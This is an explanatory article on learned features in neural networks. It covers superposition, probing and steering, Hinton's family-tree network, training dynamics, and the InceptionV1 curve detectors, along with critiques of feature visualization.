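# Learned features in deep networks: what they mean and how they transfer between tasks

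## What features, representations and transfer are

A deep neural network is a program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a series of arithmetical steps called layers. Engineers choose the number and size of the layers. A training algorithm sets the numbers inside them by going through many examples and repeatedly adjusting those numbers so that the outputs move closer to the right answers. During training, the middle layers come to encode properties of the input that nobody specified, such as whether a picture contains a curve or whether the subject of a sentence is plural. These properties are called learned features. Transfer is the reuse of a network trained on one task for another task. This is usually thought to work because the second task needs some of the same features as the first.

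### One input through a small network

In a simple example, a network detects whether there is an edge between the two pixels of a picture, which have brightness 0.2 on the left and 0.9 on the right. Its first layer has two units, or artificial neurons. Each unit multiplies the pixel values by its weights, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero (a step called ReLU). Unit A has weight −1 for the left pixel and +1 for the right, so it outputs 0.7. Unit B has the opposite weights, so its total is −0.7 and it outputs 0. These outputs are the layer's activations for this picture, and together they form the vector (0.7, 0). The last layer, or head, adds the two activations and outputs "edge" because the sum, 0.7, is above a threshold, say 0.5.

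Larger networks repeat the same step many times. In the notation of *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026), a layer sends x to σ(Wx + b), where W and b hold the weights and σ is a fixed nonlinear function, such as ReLU, that acts on each coordinate separately. The transformers behind today's language models alternate such layers with attention layers, which mix information across positions in the text. Their activation vectors have thousands of coordinates, compared with two in the toy network.

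A layer's representation is the way its activation vectors encode the inputs. The mirror image of the picture above gives (0, 0.7), so this representation records which side is brighter, although the head loses that information when it sums the activations. Adding 0.1 to both pixels doesn't change the activations, so the first layer discards overall brightness and later layers can't recover it.

### The meanings of "feature"

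Unit A carries the feature "brightness rises from left to right". The rise is a property of the picture and would exist without any network, while the 0.7 is a variable inside the network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of interpretability research, makes the same distinction in different terms. It calls the property a concept and reserves "feature" for the geometric structure in activation space that encodes it, provided the structure both predicts the concept and affects what the model does. Much of the literature uses "feature" for the encoded property itself, and must then specify separately what carries it.

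It is harder to settle which properties count as features. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions and found a problem with each. If any function of the input is a feature, then "cat plus car" is as good a feature as "cat", which seems false. If only properties that people can understand are features, then a chemical structure unknown to chemists would not be one, even if a network that predicts protein folding had found it. Their working definition was a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a unit, which they admitted is slightly circular.

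Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, count four different objects inside a network that interpretability researchers call features. In early work, a feature was a single unit. Some units are as clean as unit A, but many are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several unrelated properties, so researchers turned to directions. A direction is a fixed vector in activation space, and the projection of the activation vector onto it gives the strength of the feature. A unit is a direction that lies along one axis. The axes are somewhat special in a layer with ReLU, which acts on each coordinate separately, but not in a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that the layers read from and add to.

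"Feature" now most often means a dictionary element, also called a latent. A sparse autoencoder, which is a small auxiliary network, learns a long list of directions so that a few of them add up to any given activation vector, and each direction is a dictionary element. "Feature" can also mean a node in a circuit, the part of a network's computation that produces some behaviour. In this sense, what the node receives and passes on matters as much as which network inputs activate it. *The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* (Smith, 2024) illustrates this with the counter in a program's loop. The counter does a simple job, but it matches nothing in the program's input or output, and only someone who knows the program could say what it means.

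Learning theorists use the word "feature" in another sense, based on a kernel, a function K(x, x′) that measures how far a small training step on the example x′ shifts the network's output for x. (It is the inner product of the gradients of the outputs for x and x′ with respect to the weights.) Feature learning, in this sense, means that K changes during training. When the starting weights are very large, K hardly changes, and the network fits its data using the similarities set by those random weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (Kunin, Marchetti and colleagues, 2025) studies two-layer networks that start with very small weights. Their error falls in steps. During each long plateau, dormant units slowly turn towards useful directions. Then one of them grows quickly, the network acquires a feature, and the error drops. A network could also have a feature without any feature learning, if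 its random starting weights happened to include those of unit A.

### Are features directions?

Suppose two features are present with strengths s₁ and s₂ and directions d₁ and d₂. Under the linear representation hypothesis, the activation vector is s₁d₁ + s₂d₂. Each feature may be a very complicated function of the pixels or words; only the step from features to activations has to be linear. There is good reason to expect this linearity, because a unit in the next layer computes a weighted sum, which can pick out a direction in one step.

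The classic evidence for the linear representation hypothesis comes from word vectors, where "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands near "queen". This evidence is weaker than its fame suggests. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) notes that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, scored 75 per cent on an early test of such analogies but below 30 per cent on a larger one.

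Smith distinguished a strong form of the hypothesis, in which all or the vast majority of the features a network uses are directions, from a weak form, in which some or many are. Smith judged the weak form well supported and the strong form speculative. Researchers have since found counterexamples to the strong form, such as the circle in which some language models arrange the days of the week. Lee and colleagues object that the weak form is very hard to falsify, because a defender can dismiss any counterexample as not one of the "some" features that are directions.

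They are right that one good example is enough to prove that some features are directions, and that no number of counterexamples can refute it. For the same reason, though, this doesn't justify assuming that the next feature will be a direction, which researchers need to assume when they use linear tools. Lee and colleagues want every claim to specify the model, layer, feature and data, and to state whether it concerns how a representation forms or how it is used. Specifying the feature and the data matters because, in one result from their survey, two language models represented the relation of a country to its capital linearly, but not that of a company to its chief executive. The linear form was associated with pairs that often occur together in the training text.

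### Superposition

A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, but it can represent three features a little less accurately. In *Spectral Superposition*, Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) give the features "rock", "paper" and "scissors" the directions (½, √3/2), (½, −√3/2) and (−1, 0). These unit vectors are 120 degrees apart, so the inner product of any two is −½. If the features have strengths r, p and s, projecting the activation vector onto the rock direction gives r − p/2 − s/2, which is the correct value minus half of each of the other two. A ReLU then sets any negative result to zero.

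| Present at strength 1 | Readings for rock, paper, scissors | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| Rock | 1, −½, −½ | 1, 0, 0 |
| Rock and paper | ½, ½, −1 | ½, ½, 0 |
| All three | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

A feature that is active alone is recovered perfectly. Two features active together are each recovered at half strength, and all three together cancel, so the output is the same as when none are active.

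Whether the triangle is a good arrangement depends on how often features occur together. If each feature appears independently in one input out of a hundred, two or more occur together in about three inputs out of ten thousand, and the triangle's average squared error, summed over the three readings, is about 0.00015. A network that kept rock and paper on perpendicular axes and dropped scissors would have an error of 0.01, about 66 times as large. When each feature is present in half of all inputs, the triangle has the larger error, 0.56 compared with 0.5.

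Elhage and colleagues trained small networks to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five in a pentagon. Storing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that are not all perpendicular, is called superposition. Features stored this way interfere with one another, but the interference can be far milder in high-dimensional spaces than in a plane, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension.

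Even the triangle has two awkward consequences. If its two coordinates are units, the first outputs ½ for both rock and paper, so it is polysemantic and no single label fits it. Adding the rock direction to the activations to strengthen "rock" also lowers the readings of paper and scissors by one half each.

Overlapping directions do not always come from a shortage of dimensions. Ivanov and colleagues distinguish features that share dimensions because they almost never occur together, such as marine biology and abstract algebra, from those that do so because they are related, like the three hand signs. When features are related, the angles between their directions are part of what the representation means. Barez and colleagues stress that superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. Polysemantic units do not prove it, since they can also arise in networks with enough units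 for every feature.

### Three tests of meaning

Suppose someone claims that a direction d in a language model means "the subject is plural". To test this with Levine's example, an experimenter has the model read "The keys on the table", stops it at the last word and looks at the activation vector.

To find out what activates d, researchers run many sentences through the model, collect those with the largest projections onto d, and look for what they have in common. This test is easy to run, but its results can fit several interpretations. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cell in the visual cortex that fires at a bright patch beside a dark one. Its firing correlates with an edge in the image, with the boundary between two objects and with a small piece of texture, and correlation alone doesn't show which of these the cell represents. Automatic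 descriptions of what activates a feature are even weaker evidence, since Joshi and colleagues point out that they can score well even on random structure.

To find out what can be read from a network's activations, an experimenter chooses a property and trains a probe, a simple classifier, to recover it. The probe must be simple because a powerful classifier could do the network's processing itself. For example, the signals that leave the retina already contain the identity of the object in view, but in a form that no linear readout can use, and a powerful enough classifier could still extract it. Even when a simple probe can recover a property, the network may not use it. Linear probes recover parts of speech from the language model BERT with more than 97 per cent accuracy, but when experimenters removed the information that such probes exploit, BERT predicted words almost as well as before.

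Steering tests a feature by altering it and observing what changes. Adding d to the activation vector should raise the probability of "are" relative to "is" as the next word. Of the three tests, only steering directly tests whether the network uses d. It also has limits, because a successful intervention shows an effect only under the conditions of the experiment. It does not show that d is the only carrier of grammatical number, or that the effect will hold for other sentences.

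The tests match fairly closely the three notions of representation that Baker and colleagues find across neuroscience, computer science and philosophy: a state that carries information, one that is usable, and one that the system actually uses. Baker and colleagues do not rank the three, because different research needs different notions. Some philosophers also require that a state could be wrong about a property in order to represent it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) lists this possibility of misrepresentation alongside information and use. *Representation in large language models* (2025) traces the criterion to Harding (2023) and rejects it as a test of whether something is a representation at all. Errors are still very useful for checking a label. If d is high for "The key on the tables", then either the model has misrepresented the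 subject or d does not represent "plural subject" and follows the nearest noun instead. Steering on a few such sentences would help to decide between these explanations.

### The vocabulary of transfer

The first task a network learns is called the source task, and training on it is called pre-training. For an image classifier, the source task is often sorting a large collection of labelled photographs, and for a language model it is predicting the next word or word-fragment across a huge body of text. The new task is called the target task. Its answers are usually of a different kind, so the engineer normally replaces the old head with a new one.

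The main choice is what to do with the remaining layers. Freezing them means keeping their weights fixed. Linear probing freezes everything except a new linear head. The procedure is the same as for the probe above, but the classifier is now meant to perform the target task rather than to show what the activations contain. Fine-tuning continues training some or all of the old weights on the target task. With frozen layers, the learning theorist's kernel K(x, x′) is the inner product of the two activation vectors (plus a constant if the head has a bias). Training the head cannot change this kernel, so there is no feature learning in that sense. Fine-tuning can change the kernel, so it allows feature learning.

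The two-pixel network shows when linear probing is enough and when fine-tuning is needed. If the target task is to say which side is brighter, linear probing works, because a head with weights +1 for unit A and −1 for unit B gives a positive output when the right side is brighter and a negative one when the left side is. If the task is to report average brightness, no head can succeed, because the frozen layer doesn't preserve that information. Fine-tuning could succeed by changing both of unit A's weights to ½, so that unit A computes average brightness. Unit A's old label would then be false, and if the old head were put back, the network would report an edge in a plain grey picture with both pixels at 0.8.

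## The family-tree network: how training produces feature detectors

The two-pixel network detects edges because someone chose its weights for that purpose. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that training can find feature-detecting weights from examples alone, in a network small enough for a reader to inspect each weight.

### Two families with one structure

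The network was trained on the relationships among 24 people, 12 English and 12 Italian, whose family trees have the same shape. In the English tree, Christopher and Penelope are the parents of Arthur and Victoria, and Andrew and Christine are the parents of James and Jennifer. Victoria is married to James, and their children are Colin and Charlotte. Arthur's wife, Margaret, and Jennifer's husband, Charles, married into the family. Each English person has an Italian counterpart in the same position. For example, Alfonso corresponds to Colin and Marco to James.

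The network receives a person and one of 12 relationships, such as "father" or "niece", and has to name everyone who fits. Given Colin and "aunt", for example, it has to name both Margaret and Jennifer, and this counts as one fact. Each of the two families yields 52 such facts. Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 and kept four for testing.

The input layer has one unit for each person and one for each relationship. To ask for Colin's aunts, the experimenter sets the "Colin" and "aunt" units to 1 and all others to 0. This input doesn't encode that Colin is English or young, and the input patterns for any two people are equally different. The 24 person units feed a group of six units, and the 12 relationship units feed another six. Both groups feed 12 central units, which feed six more, and these feed 24 output units, one for each possible answer. The later layers receive information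 about Colin only through the first group of six units, as six numbers between 0 and 1.

### Backpropagation in one worked example

The training method was backpropagation, which Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams presented in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (*Nature*, 1986). It calculates how much the network's error would change if each weight moved slightly, and moves every weight in the direction that reduces the error.

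Each unit j adds up its weighted inputs, xⱼ = Σ wⱼᵢyᵢ, and outputs yⱼ = 1/(1 + e^(−xⱼ)). This S-shaped function, called the sigmoid, keeps the output between 0 and 1. The error is E = ½Σ(y − d)², where y is an output unit's actual output and d is its desired output. Hidden units, which lie between the input and output units, have no desired outputs.

This example uses a chain of three units: Colin's input unit, one hidden unit and the output unit for James, which should output 1. The lower weight is 0.2 and the upper weight is 0.3, both within the range of −0.3 to 0.3 from which Hinton drew the starting weights. In the table, "slope" means the derivative of E with respect to the quantity named.

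| Quantity | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden unit's output | 1/(1 + e^(−0.2)) | 0.550 |
| Total input to the James unit | 0.3 × 0.550 | 0.165 |
| James unit's output | 1/(1 + e^(−0.165)) | 0.541 |
| Slope for that output | 0.541 − 1 | −0.459 |
| Slope for the James unit's total input | −0.459 × 0.541 × 0.459 | −0.114 |
| **Slope for the upper weight** | −0.114 × 0.550 | −0.063 |
| Slope for the hidden unit's output | −0.114 × 0.3 | −0.0342 |
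| Slope for the hidden unit's total input | −0.0342 × 0.550 × 0.450 | −0.0085 |
| **Slope for the lower weight** | −0.0085 × 1 | −0.0085 |

The first three rows run forwards through the network and the rest run backwards. Passing back through a sigmoid multiplies the slope by y(1 − y), and passing back along a connection multiplies it by the weight. A hidden unit that feeds several others adds up the slopes that come back from them.

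Training then multiplies each weight's slope by a learning rate and subtracts the result from the weight. With a learning rate of 1, the upper weight rises from 0.3 to 0.363 and the lower from 0.2 to 0.2085, and the output for James rises from 0.541 to 0.550. Hinton used much smaller rates, 0.005 at first and later 0.01. Before each change he summed the slopes over all 100 facts, and he added a fraction of the previous change to keep the weights moving in a consistent direction.

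Training took 1,500 passes through the facts. After every weight update, Hinton shrank each weight by 0.2 per cent. This weight decay left large weights only where they helped reduce the error, which made the network easier to interpret. By the end, every correct output on the training facts was above 0.8 and every other output was below 0.2.

### What the six units came to encode

Only one person unit is on at a time, so the 24 weights into a hidden unit list its response to each person. Judging by these weights, unit 1 mainly separates the English from the Italians. Unit 2 encodes generation, with an intermediate activation for the middle generation, and unit 6 encodes the person's branch of the family. Hinton did not label the other three units.

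Hinton suggested specifying the set of people who turn a unit on, to avoid arguing over whether the unit really means "old". This doesn't establish what later layers do with the unit, which Hinton did not test by steering.

None of the six encodes a person's sex, although sex seems an obvious thing to record about a relative. Hinton explained that the sex of the person in the question adds no information, because the relationship already determines the sex of the answer. An aunt is a woman regardless of whose aunt she is. One of the six relationship units only predicted the sex of the answer. Hinton argued that if the list had included "spouse", there would have been more pressure to encode the first person's sex. Training produced the features that these 12 questions required, a narrower set than a person would list.

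The central layer combines the features. In their lecture slides *Learning to predict the next word*, Hinton, Srivastava and Swersky give the example that if the person belongs to generation 3 and the relationship goes up one generation, the answer belongs to generation 2. Such a rule covers many facts in both families. Most of the six units ignore nationality, so Colin and Alfonso have very similar codes, and a weight change that improves the answer to "Who is Colin's father?" tends to improve the answer to the same question about Alfonso.

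The network's small errors support this account. On all four test facts, it slightly activated the correct person's counterpart in the other family, which we would not expect if it had stored each fact separately. However, Hinton trained the network on both families together, so the sharing took place within one task, and transfer between separately defined tasks is a harder test.

### How much four test facts prove

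Hinton trained the network twice, starting from different random weights. It got all four test facts right in one run and three in the other, where "right" meant that the correct output was above 0.5 and all the others were below 0.5. Random guessing would pick the right person about once in 24 tries. Simple association would do worse, because during training the person in each test question had appeared with other answers but never with the correct one.

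So the network was not guessing, but four facts are too few to show how reliable it was. A network with a true success rate of one half would get all four right in one run out of 16, and at least three right in five runs out of 16. Training also covered 96 per cent of the facts, so the test does not show how many could be left out before the network failed. Later accounts simplified the result. Rumelhart and colleagues reported only that the network generalised correctly to the four facts, while the slides of Hinton and colleagues put the score at "about 3/4". The weights are better evidence for the features than the test is.

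### Why strong patterns come first

Backpropagation explains each change in a weight, but not why thousands of changes add up to a feature like generation. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2018), in *A mathematical theory of semantic development in deep neural networks*, found an exact answer for a simplified network. They removed the sigmoid, so the network's output is W²W¹x, and trained it to predict the properties of items, such as that a canary can move and fly. A single matrix could compute anything this network can, but it would learn differently.

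The theory starts from the correlations between items and properties, and splits them into modes by a standard method, singular value decomposition. A mode pairs a pattern across items with a pattern across properties. In their example with a canary, a salmon, an oak and a rose, a strong mode separates animals from plants and goes with the ability to move. Weaker modes separate the canary from the salmon and the oak from the rose. If the starting weights are small and the inputs uncorrelated, each mode grows independently, and the amount a that the network has learned of a mode with strength s is

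a(t) = s·e^(2st/τ) / (e^(2st/τ) − 1 + s/a₀),

where a₀ is the starting value and τ sets the unit of time. This formula solves the equation da/dt = 2a(s − a)/τ, in which growth is proportional to what the network has already learned. The reason is visible in the worked example above: the slope for the lower weight contains the upper weight as a factor, so neither layer can change quickly until the other has grown.

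The table below shows how a strong mode (s = 3) and a weak mode (s = 1) develop when a₀ = 0.01. The last column gives the values for a single-layer network whose weights start at zero.

| Time, in units of τ | Strong mode, two layers | Weak mode, two layers | Either mode, one layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6% | 3% | 39% |
| 1 | 57% | 7% | 63% |
| 1.5 | 96% | 17% | 78% |
| 3 | 100% | 80% | 95% |

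The two-layer network learns the strong mode almost completely before it makes much progress on the weak one, whereas the one-layer network learns both at the same pace. Saxe and colleagues proved that in data with a hierarchy, broad distinctions have larger values of s than fine ones, so a deep network separates animals from plants before it separates birds from fish. The network's mistaken prediction that a salmon can fly rises as it learns what animals have in common, then falls once it has learned how fish differ from birds.

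In the family trees, a regularity shared by both families appears in twice as many facts as one found only in the Italian family. The theory implies that the shared regularity should be stronger and that the network should learn it sooner.

The linear theory explains only part of the result, because no linear network could answer all the questions. James is Victoria's husband and Jennifer's brother, but he is neither Victoria's brother nor Jennifer's husband. In a linear network, the person and the relationship each add a fixed amount to the score for James. The scores for the two correct combinations therefore add up to the same total as the scores for the two incorrect ones, so no threshold can accept both correct combinations and reject both incorrect ones. Combining features in the central layer requires the sigmoid.

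The theory also allows any rotation of the hidden representation. It predicts that a direction in activation space will encode generation, but not that a dedicated unit will, as one did in Hinton's network. The sigmoid may have favoured that arrangement because it acts on each unit separately.

### Lazy and rich training

All this depends on small starting weights. Suppose a network with one hidden unit outputs w₂w₁x, and the product w₂w₁ has to rise by 1 to fit the data. If both weights start at 0.01, each must grow a hundredfold, but if both start at 10, each needs to reach only about 10.05. The kernel K(x, x′) measures how far a training step on one example shifts the output for another. Here it equals (w₁² + w₂²)xx′, and the factor w₁² + w₂² goes from 0.0002 to 2 in the first network and from 200 to 202 in the second. Theorists call training "rich" when it changes the kernel substantially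 and "lazy" when it barely does.

If training were lazy in the family-tree network, Colin and Alfonso would keep their unrelated random codes. Random codes were common in research in 1986. Hinton objected that using them discards one of the most interesting aspects of representing a concept by a pattern over several units: similar concepts can have similar codes, which lets a network generalise from one to another.

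In Kunin and colleagues' theory of rich training in two-layer networks, the next dormant unit to become active is the first to accumulate enough "utility", the average product of a unit's output and the remaining error. In networks that learn modular addition (addition on a clock face), the features are waves of different frequencies, and the theory predicts that they appear in order from the largest component to the smallest. The linear theory predicts the same strongest-first order, but the units in these networks are nonlinear. No one has yet proved in general that the theory matches real training in the limit of very small weights, though Kunin and colleagues have proved it for a particularly simple kind of linear network.

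Features can also keep changing after the network has fitted its training data. Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026), in *Are UFOs Real?*, trained a small transformer on division modulo 97. It fitted the training problems in under 1,000 steps but solved almost none of the held-out problems for tens of thousands more, reaching 99 per cent accuracy on them at about step 79,000. This delayed generalisation is known as grokking. Regular patterns were forming in the hidden units throughout the delay, so a low training error is compatible with very different features.

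### Correct outputs from disorderly features

Kumar, Clune and colleagues argued in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that the difference may persist even when the outputs are perfect. They hypothesised that ordinary gradient descent towards a fixed goal tends to produce fractured, entangled representations. A representation is fractured if the network handles one concept with several disconnected mechanisms, and entangled if things that should vary independently affect one another. The opposite is a unified, factored representation, like a well-organised program that defines each function once.

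Kumar and colleagues' main evidence is a pair of networks that draw the same skull. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and outputs its colour, so one picture shows the network's response to every possible input, and another can show the responses of any hidden unit. The first network came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors chose the images they liked and an evolutionary algorithm altered the networks that drew them. To make the second, Kumar and colleagues converted the first into ordinary layers, randomised the weights of a copy and trained it by gradient descent to reproduce the skull.

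The evolved and trained networks produce practically identical images of a skull. In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in early layers and persists, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. The trained network does not encode the two sides symmetrically until its output layer. Changing a single weight in the evolved network can widen the mouth or make the skull wink, whereas in the trained network it produces only meaningless distortions. *Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) describes such pairs of networks as equivalent under observation but not under intervention.

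Kumar and colleagues checked whether the trained network has tidy features along directions that do not line up with its units. The principal components of each layer were only slightly more orderly than the individual units, and changing weights along random directions again distorted the skull. Networks with ReLU units showed similar disorder.

The comparison is still lopsided. The evolved network produced the target image, so a tidy solution was guaranteed to exist, and people had steered that network's evolution. The network trained by gradient descent was given every pixel, so exploiting the symmetry would not have helped it. Hinton's network, by contrast, had a narrow layer and weight decay, both of which favour shared features. Gradient descent may not be the cause of the bloat, since Kumar and colleagues cite earlier work in which evolution towards a fixed target image also produced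 bloated networks.

Kumar and colleagues' evidence for large language models is indirect. GPT-3 added up pencils, pens and erasers correctly in all three tries, but failed in all three with chickens, ducks and geese. They took this as a sign that the model used separate procedures for the same sum. GPT-4 does not make this mistake, and they acknowledge that its procedures may have merged, or that more training data may simply have covered the gaps.

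One reply is that gradient descent can find orderly features if the network has the right shape. In *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime*, Do, Shah and colleagues (2026) repeatedly removed units that closely duplicated others and retrained the rest, in one case cutting a network from 5,477 weights to 343. The remaining units showed much clearer symmetry. To score a network, they altered each weight in turn and counted how often an image-recognition model still identified the resulting image as a skull, butterfly or apple. This score has a weakness, since a weight that does nothing would also pass. Networks cut to the same size by three standard pruning methods scored zero on every image. Theirs always scored above zero, though as low as 0.05 on the skull, and did best at a particular depth for each image. They explain this narrow range of depths with a theory of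 how much of the space of solutions is orderly at a given width and depth. The result also partly supports Kumar and colleagues, who had suggested pruning as a remedy, because gradient descent without pruning produced the disorder they described.

The other reply came from a group that includes two people who proposed the original hypothesis. Sheppard and colleagues trained a second, small network to compress the main network's activations, and penalised the main network when the compression failed. With this penalty, gradient descent produced more symmetrical features for the butterfly, though not from every random start. On division modulo 97, the best version cut the median time to grokking from 98,000 steps to 8,000. In some set-ups, a compressor with fixed random weights also reduced the time, to as little as 33,000 steps. So part of the benefit may come from forcing activations into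 fewer dimensions, as Hinton's six units did, rather than from anything the second network learned about regularity.

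## Curve detectors in an image classifier: three accounts of one feature

Gradient descent produced disorderly units in the trained skull network, but it has produced some very orderly ones in other networks. The best-studied are in InceptionV1, a 2014 image classifier that sorts photographs into the 1,000 categories of the ImageNet collection. None of those categories is "curve", yet training produced ten units in mixed3b, an early layer, that respond to curved lines and edges, each at a different angle.

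Researchers have described these curve detectors in three ways. A group at OpenAI studied them in 2020 as individual units. In 2024 a sparse autoencoder produced latents for angles that none of the ten units covered. In 2026 another group treated the whole set as one continuous shape in activation space. All three accounts concern the angle of a curve in the picture, but they differ on what represents it.

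InceptionV1 is a convolutional network, so it applies the same weights at every position in the image. A unit here is one such set of weights, and it outputs a separate activation for each position.

### Four claims about a unit

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) chose curve detectors as a test case because they lie between edge detectors, which nearly everyone accepts, and detectors for ears or cars, which many researchers doubted. The group then studied the ten units for months. They distinguished four possible meanings of "this unit detects curves" and did most of the manual work on unit 379 of layer mixed3b (3b:379).

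| Claim | Meaning | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Causality | Curves make the unit fire, rather than something that tends to accompany curves | Feature visualization and attribution |
| Generality | The unit responds to curves of many sizes, colours and textures | Drawn curves |
| Purity | The unit has no unrelated second meaning | Hand-labelled images at every level of activation |
| Family | Together, the units cover all angles | Tuning curves |

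"Causality" here concerns what makes the unit fire. Whether the unit affects the network's answers is a separate matter, which steering would test.

Feature visualization starts from random noise and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the unit's activation, using backpropagation with the network's weights fixed. For the curve units, it always produced pictures of curves, even when the researchers added a term that rewarded variety. Olah and colleagues regarded this as causal evidence, since everything in the final picture is there because it made the unit fire more.

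Photographs are harder to interpret. Many of those that activate 3b:379 most strongly show clocks, so the unit could be detecting clocks rather than curves. Attribution helps to settle which. Before the ReLU, the unit's input is a weighted sum of activations in the previous layer, so multiplying each activation by its weight gives that earlier unit's exact contribution. The researchers again used feature visualization, this time to draw what the main contributors respond to, and the drawings highlighted curves in the photographs.

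To test purity, one researcher sorted over 800 images by hand without seeing the unit's activations. The sample had equal numbers of images from each band of activation. The researcher labeled each image "curve", "imperfect curve", "unrelated" or "opposing curve", which meant a curve more than 45 degrees away from the unit's angle. The labels separated well by activation. Strong activations came from clear curves, and weak ones came from curves that were too flat or slightly off-angle. Total inputs near zero came mostly from straight lines, and the most negative came from opposing curves.

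Some images that the researcher had labelled "unrelated" still activated the unit. Attribution suggested that many of them contained faint curves. After looking at hundreds of arcs, the researcher had begun to see afterimages and could no longer tell whether the faint curves were real.

### Rare curves, large share

The unit's total input averages about −200, so after the ReLU it outputs zero at roughly 89 per cent of positions. Among the other 11 per cent, frequency falls exponentially as activation rises. The strong responses to clear curves are too rare to be visible on a histogram of activations. A sceptic could reasonably ask why the unit should be labelled for such rare responses.

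The researchers answered by weighting each activation by its size. In an invented example, a unit outputs 0 at 890 of 1,000 positions, 50 at another 100, and 600 at the last 10. Those 10 are 1 per cent of the positions but contribute 6,000 of the 11,000 units of activation, or about 55 per cent. For the real 3b:379, curves and imperfect curves together also make up 55 per cent of the expected activation. This measure is sensible because the next layer multiplies each activation by a weight, so activations of zero contribute nothing to the result.

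It still leaves 45 per cent for images that the researcher did not label as curves of the right kind. The group attributed this remainder to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the unit misfire, which is plausible but depends on the attribution drawings. The work also supports the claim that strong firing indicates a curve much better than the claim that the unit fires for every curve. If 2 per cent of the 890 silent positions in the example contained a curve, the unit would miss about 18 curves, more than it detects strongly. The group declined to estimate what fraction of all curves the unit detects, because labelling errors among the many silent cases would make the estimate unreliable.

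### Drawn curves and tuning curves

Photographs don't come with labels for angle and radius, so the researchers drew their own curves and varied each property separately. Some of these simple drawings raised the units' activations up to 24 standard deviations above their average on ImageNet. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour made little difference. Sharp corners produced weaker responses than arcs, and the response grew steadily as the researchers rounded the corner.

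In the same drawings, barely visible changes in angle or curvature could move the activation by several standard deviations, so the detectors are fragile. They also respond to short lines perpendicular to the curve, like the marks around a clock face. Curve detectors in many other vision models do the same, and nobody has established why.

To test the claim that the detectors form a family, the researchers rotated photographs that strongly activated one of them. As the photographs turned, that detector's activation fell in a bell shape while its neighbour's rose. Neuroscientists call a graph of activation against a property such as angle a tuning curve. The ten tuning curves, arranged around a circle, covered most angles but left two large gaps. The researchers thought that "double curve" units, which respond to curves at two different angles, helped to fill these gaps.

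In the next layer, mixed4a, angle alone is a less useful label. Unit 4a:406 seemed to detect upward-facing curves, but it also had unexplained responses at two other angles. The researchers then looked at photographs that activated it, and many showed the tops of cups and pans seen from the side. They concluded that "tilted circle in three dimensions" was a better description, and acknowledged that choosing a label at this stage takes some judgement.

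### A curve detector written by hand

Olah and colleagues also traced how the units work. A curve detector in mixed3b gets most of its input from simpler curve and line detectors in the layer before, through a 5 × 5 grid of weights for each one. When an earlier detector has a similar angle, the positive weights in its grid form a curve, so the total input is high when short pieces of curve line up along a longer one. The weights for earlier detectors with the opposite angle are negative.

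In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) tested this explanation by writing a short program that set about 50,000 weights, for hundreds of units over five layers, without copying the learned values. Striped filters fed into detectors for short lines, which fed into detectors for longer lines and small curves, which fed into the final curve detectors. The task was manageable because each family of units consists of rotated copies of one pattern. The hand-written detectors responded much like the learned ones to drawn curves of many angles and radii.

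Similar responses alone would not show that the replacement and the original work the same way, since the two skull networks produced the same picture by different means. But the design came from reading the real network's weights, and the replacement confirmed that the design works. The replacement did not handle colours and textures as well as the original. Handling them may depend on the many small weights whose role Olah and colleagues said they did not understand.

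### How far to trust feature visualization

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, questioned the method that supported the causality claim. They began by deceiving it on purpose. They took two units in the last layer of InceptionV1, F for feathers and D for doughnuts, and trained a small classifier E to output 1 for a photograph and 0 for a synthetic visualization. Then they wired up a new unit A which, with k a very large constant, in effect computes

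A = ReLU(F − k(1 − E)) + ReLU(D − kE).

For a photograph, E = 1, so the second term is zero and A responds to feathers. During feature visualization, E = 0, so A behaves like D and the resulting image shows a doughnut. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits throughout the layer, which let them shuffle all its visualizations or turn them into the Mona Lisa, while the network's accuracy dropped only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent. A dishonest developer could therefore badly mislead an auditor who relied on these images.

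They also tested the original InceptionV1, which nobody had tampered with. If the visualization for "cat" shows how the network recognises cats, it should activate roughly the same units in the intermediate layers as photographs of cats do. They measured this similarity layer by layer, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The visualizations scored close to 0 through the first two-thirds of the layers, and their scores rose only in the last third.

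Geirhos and colleagues also proved that better visualizations would not solve the problem. Feature visualization finds, at best, the inputs where a unit's activation is highest and lowest, and very different functions can have the same extremes. For example, x and x¹⁰⁰ both rise from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1, but at x = 0.9 the first is 0.9 and the second is about 0.00003. They showed that for neural networks in general, knowing the extremes cannot guarantee a better prediction of the unit's activation than always guessing the midpoint.

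These results weaken the case for curve detectors less than they might seem to. The layer-by-layer check used units in the last layer, whose visualizations depend on the whole network, whereas a curve detector is only a few layers from the pixels. The theorem applies to someone who knows only the extremes, but the OpenAI group had warned about this and labelled images from the whole range. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualization alongside other methods, to explore rather than to confirm, which is close to what the group did.

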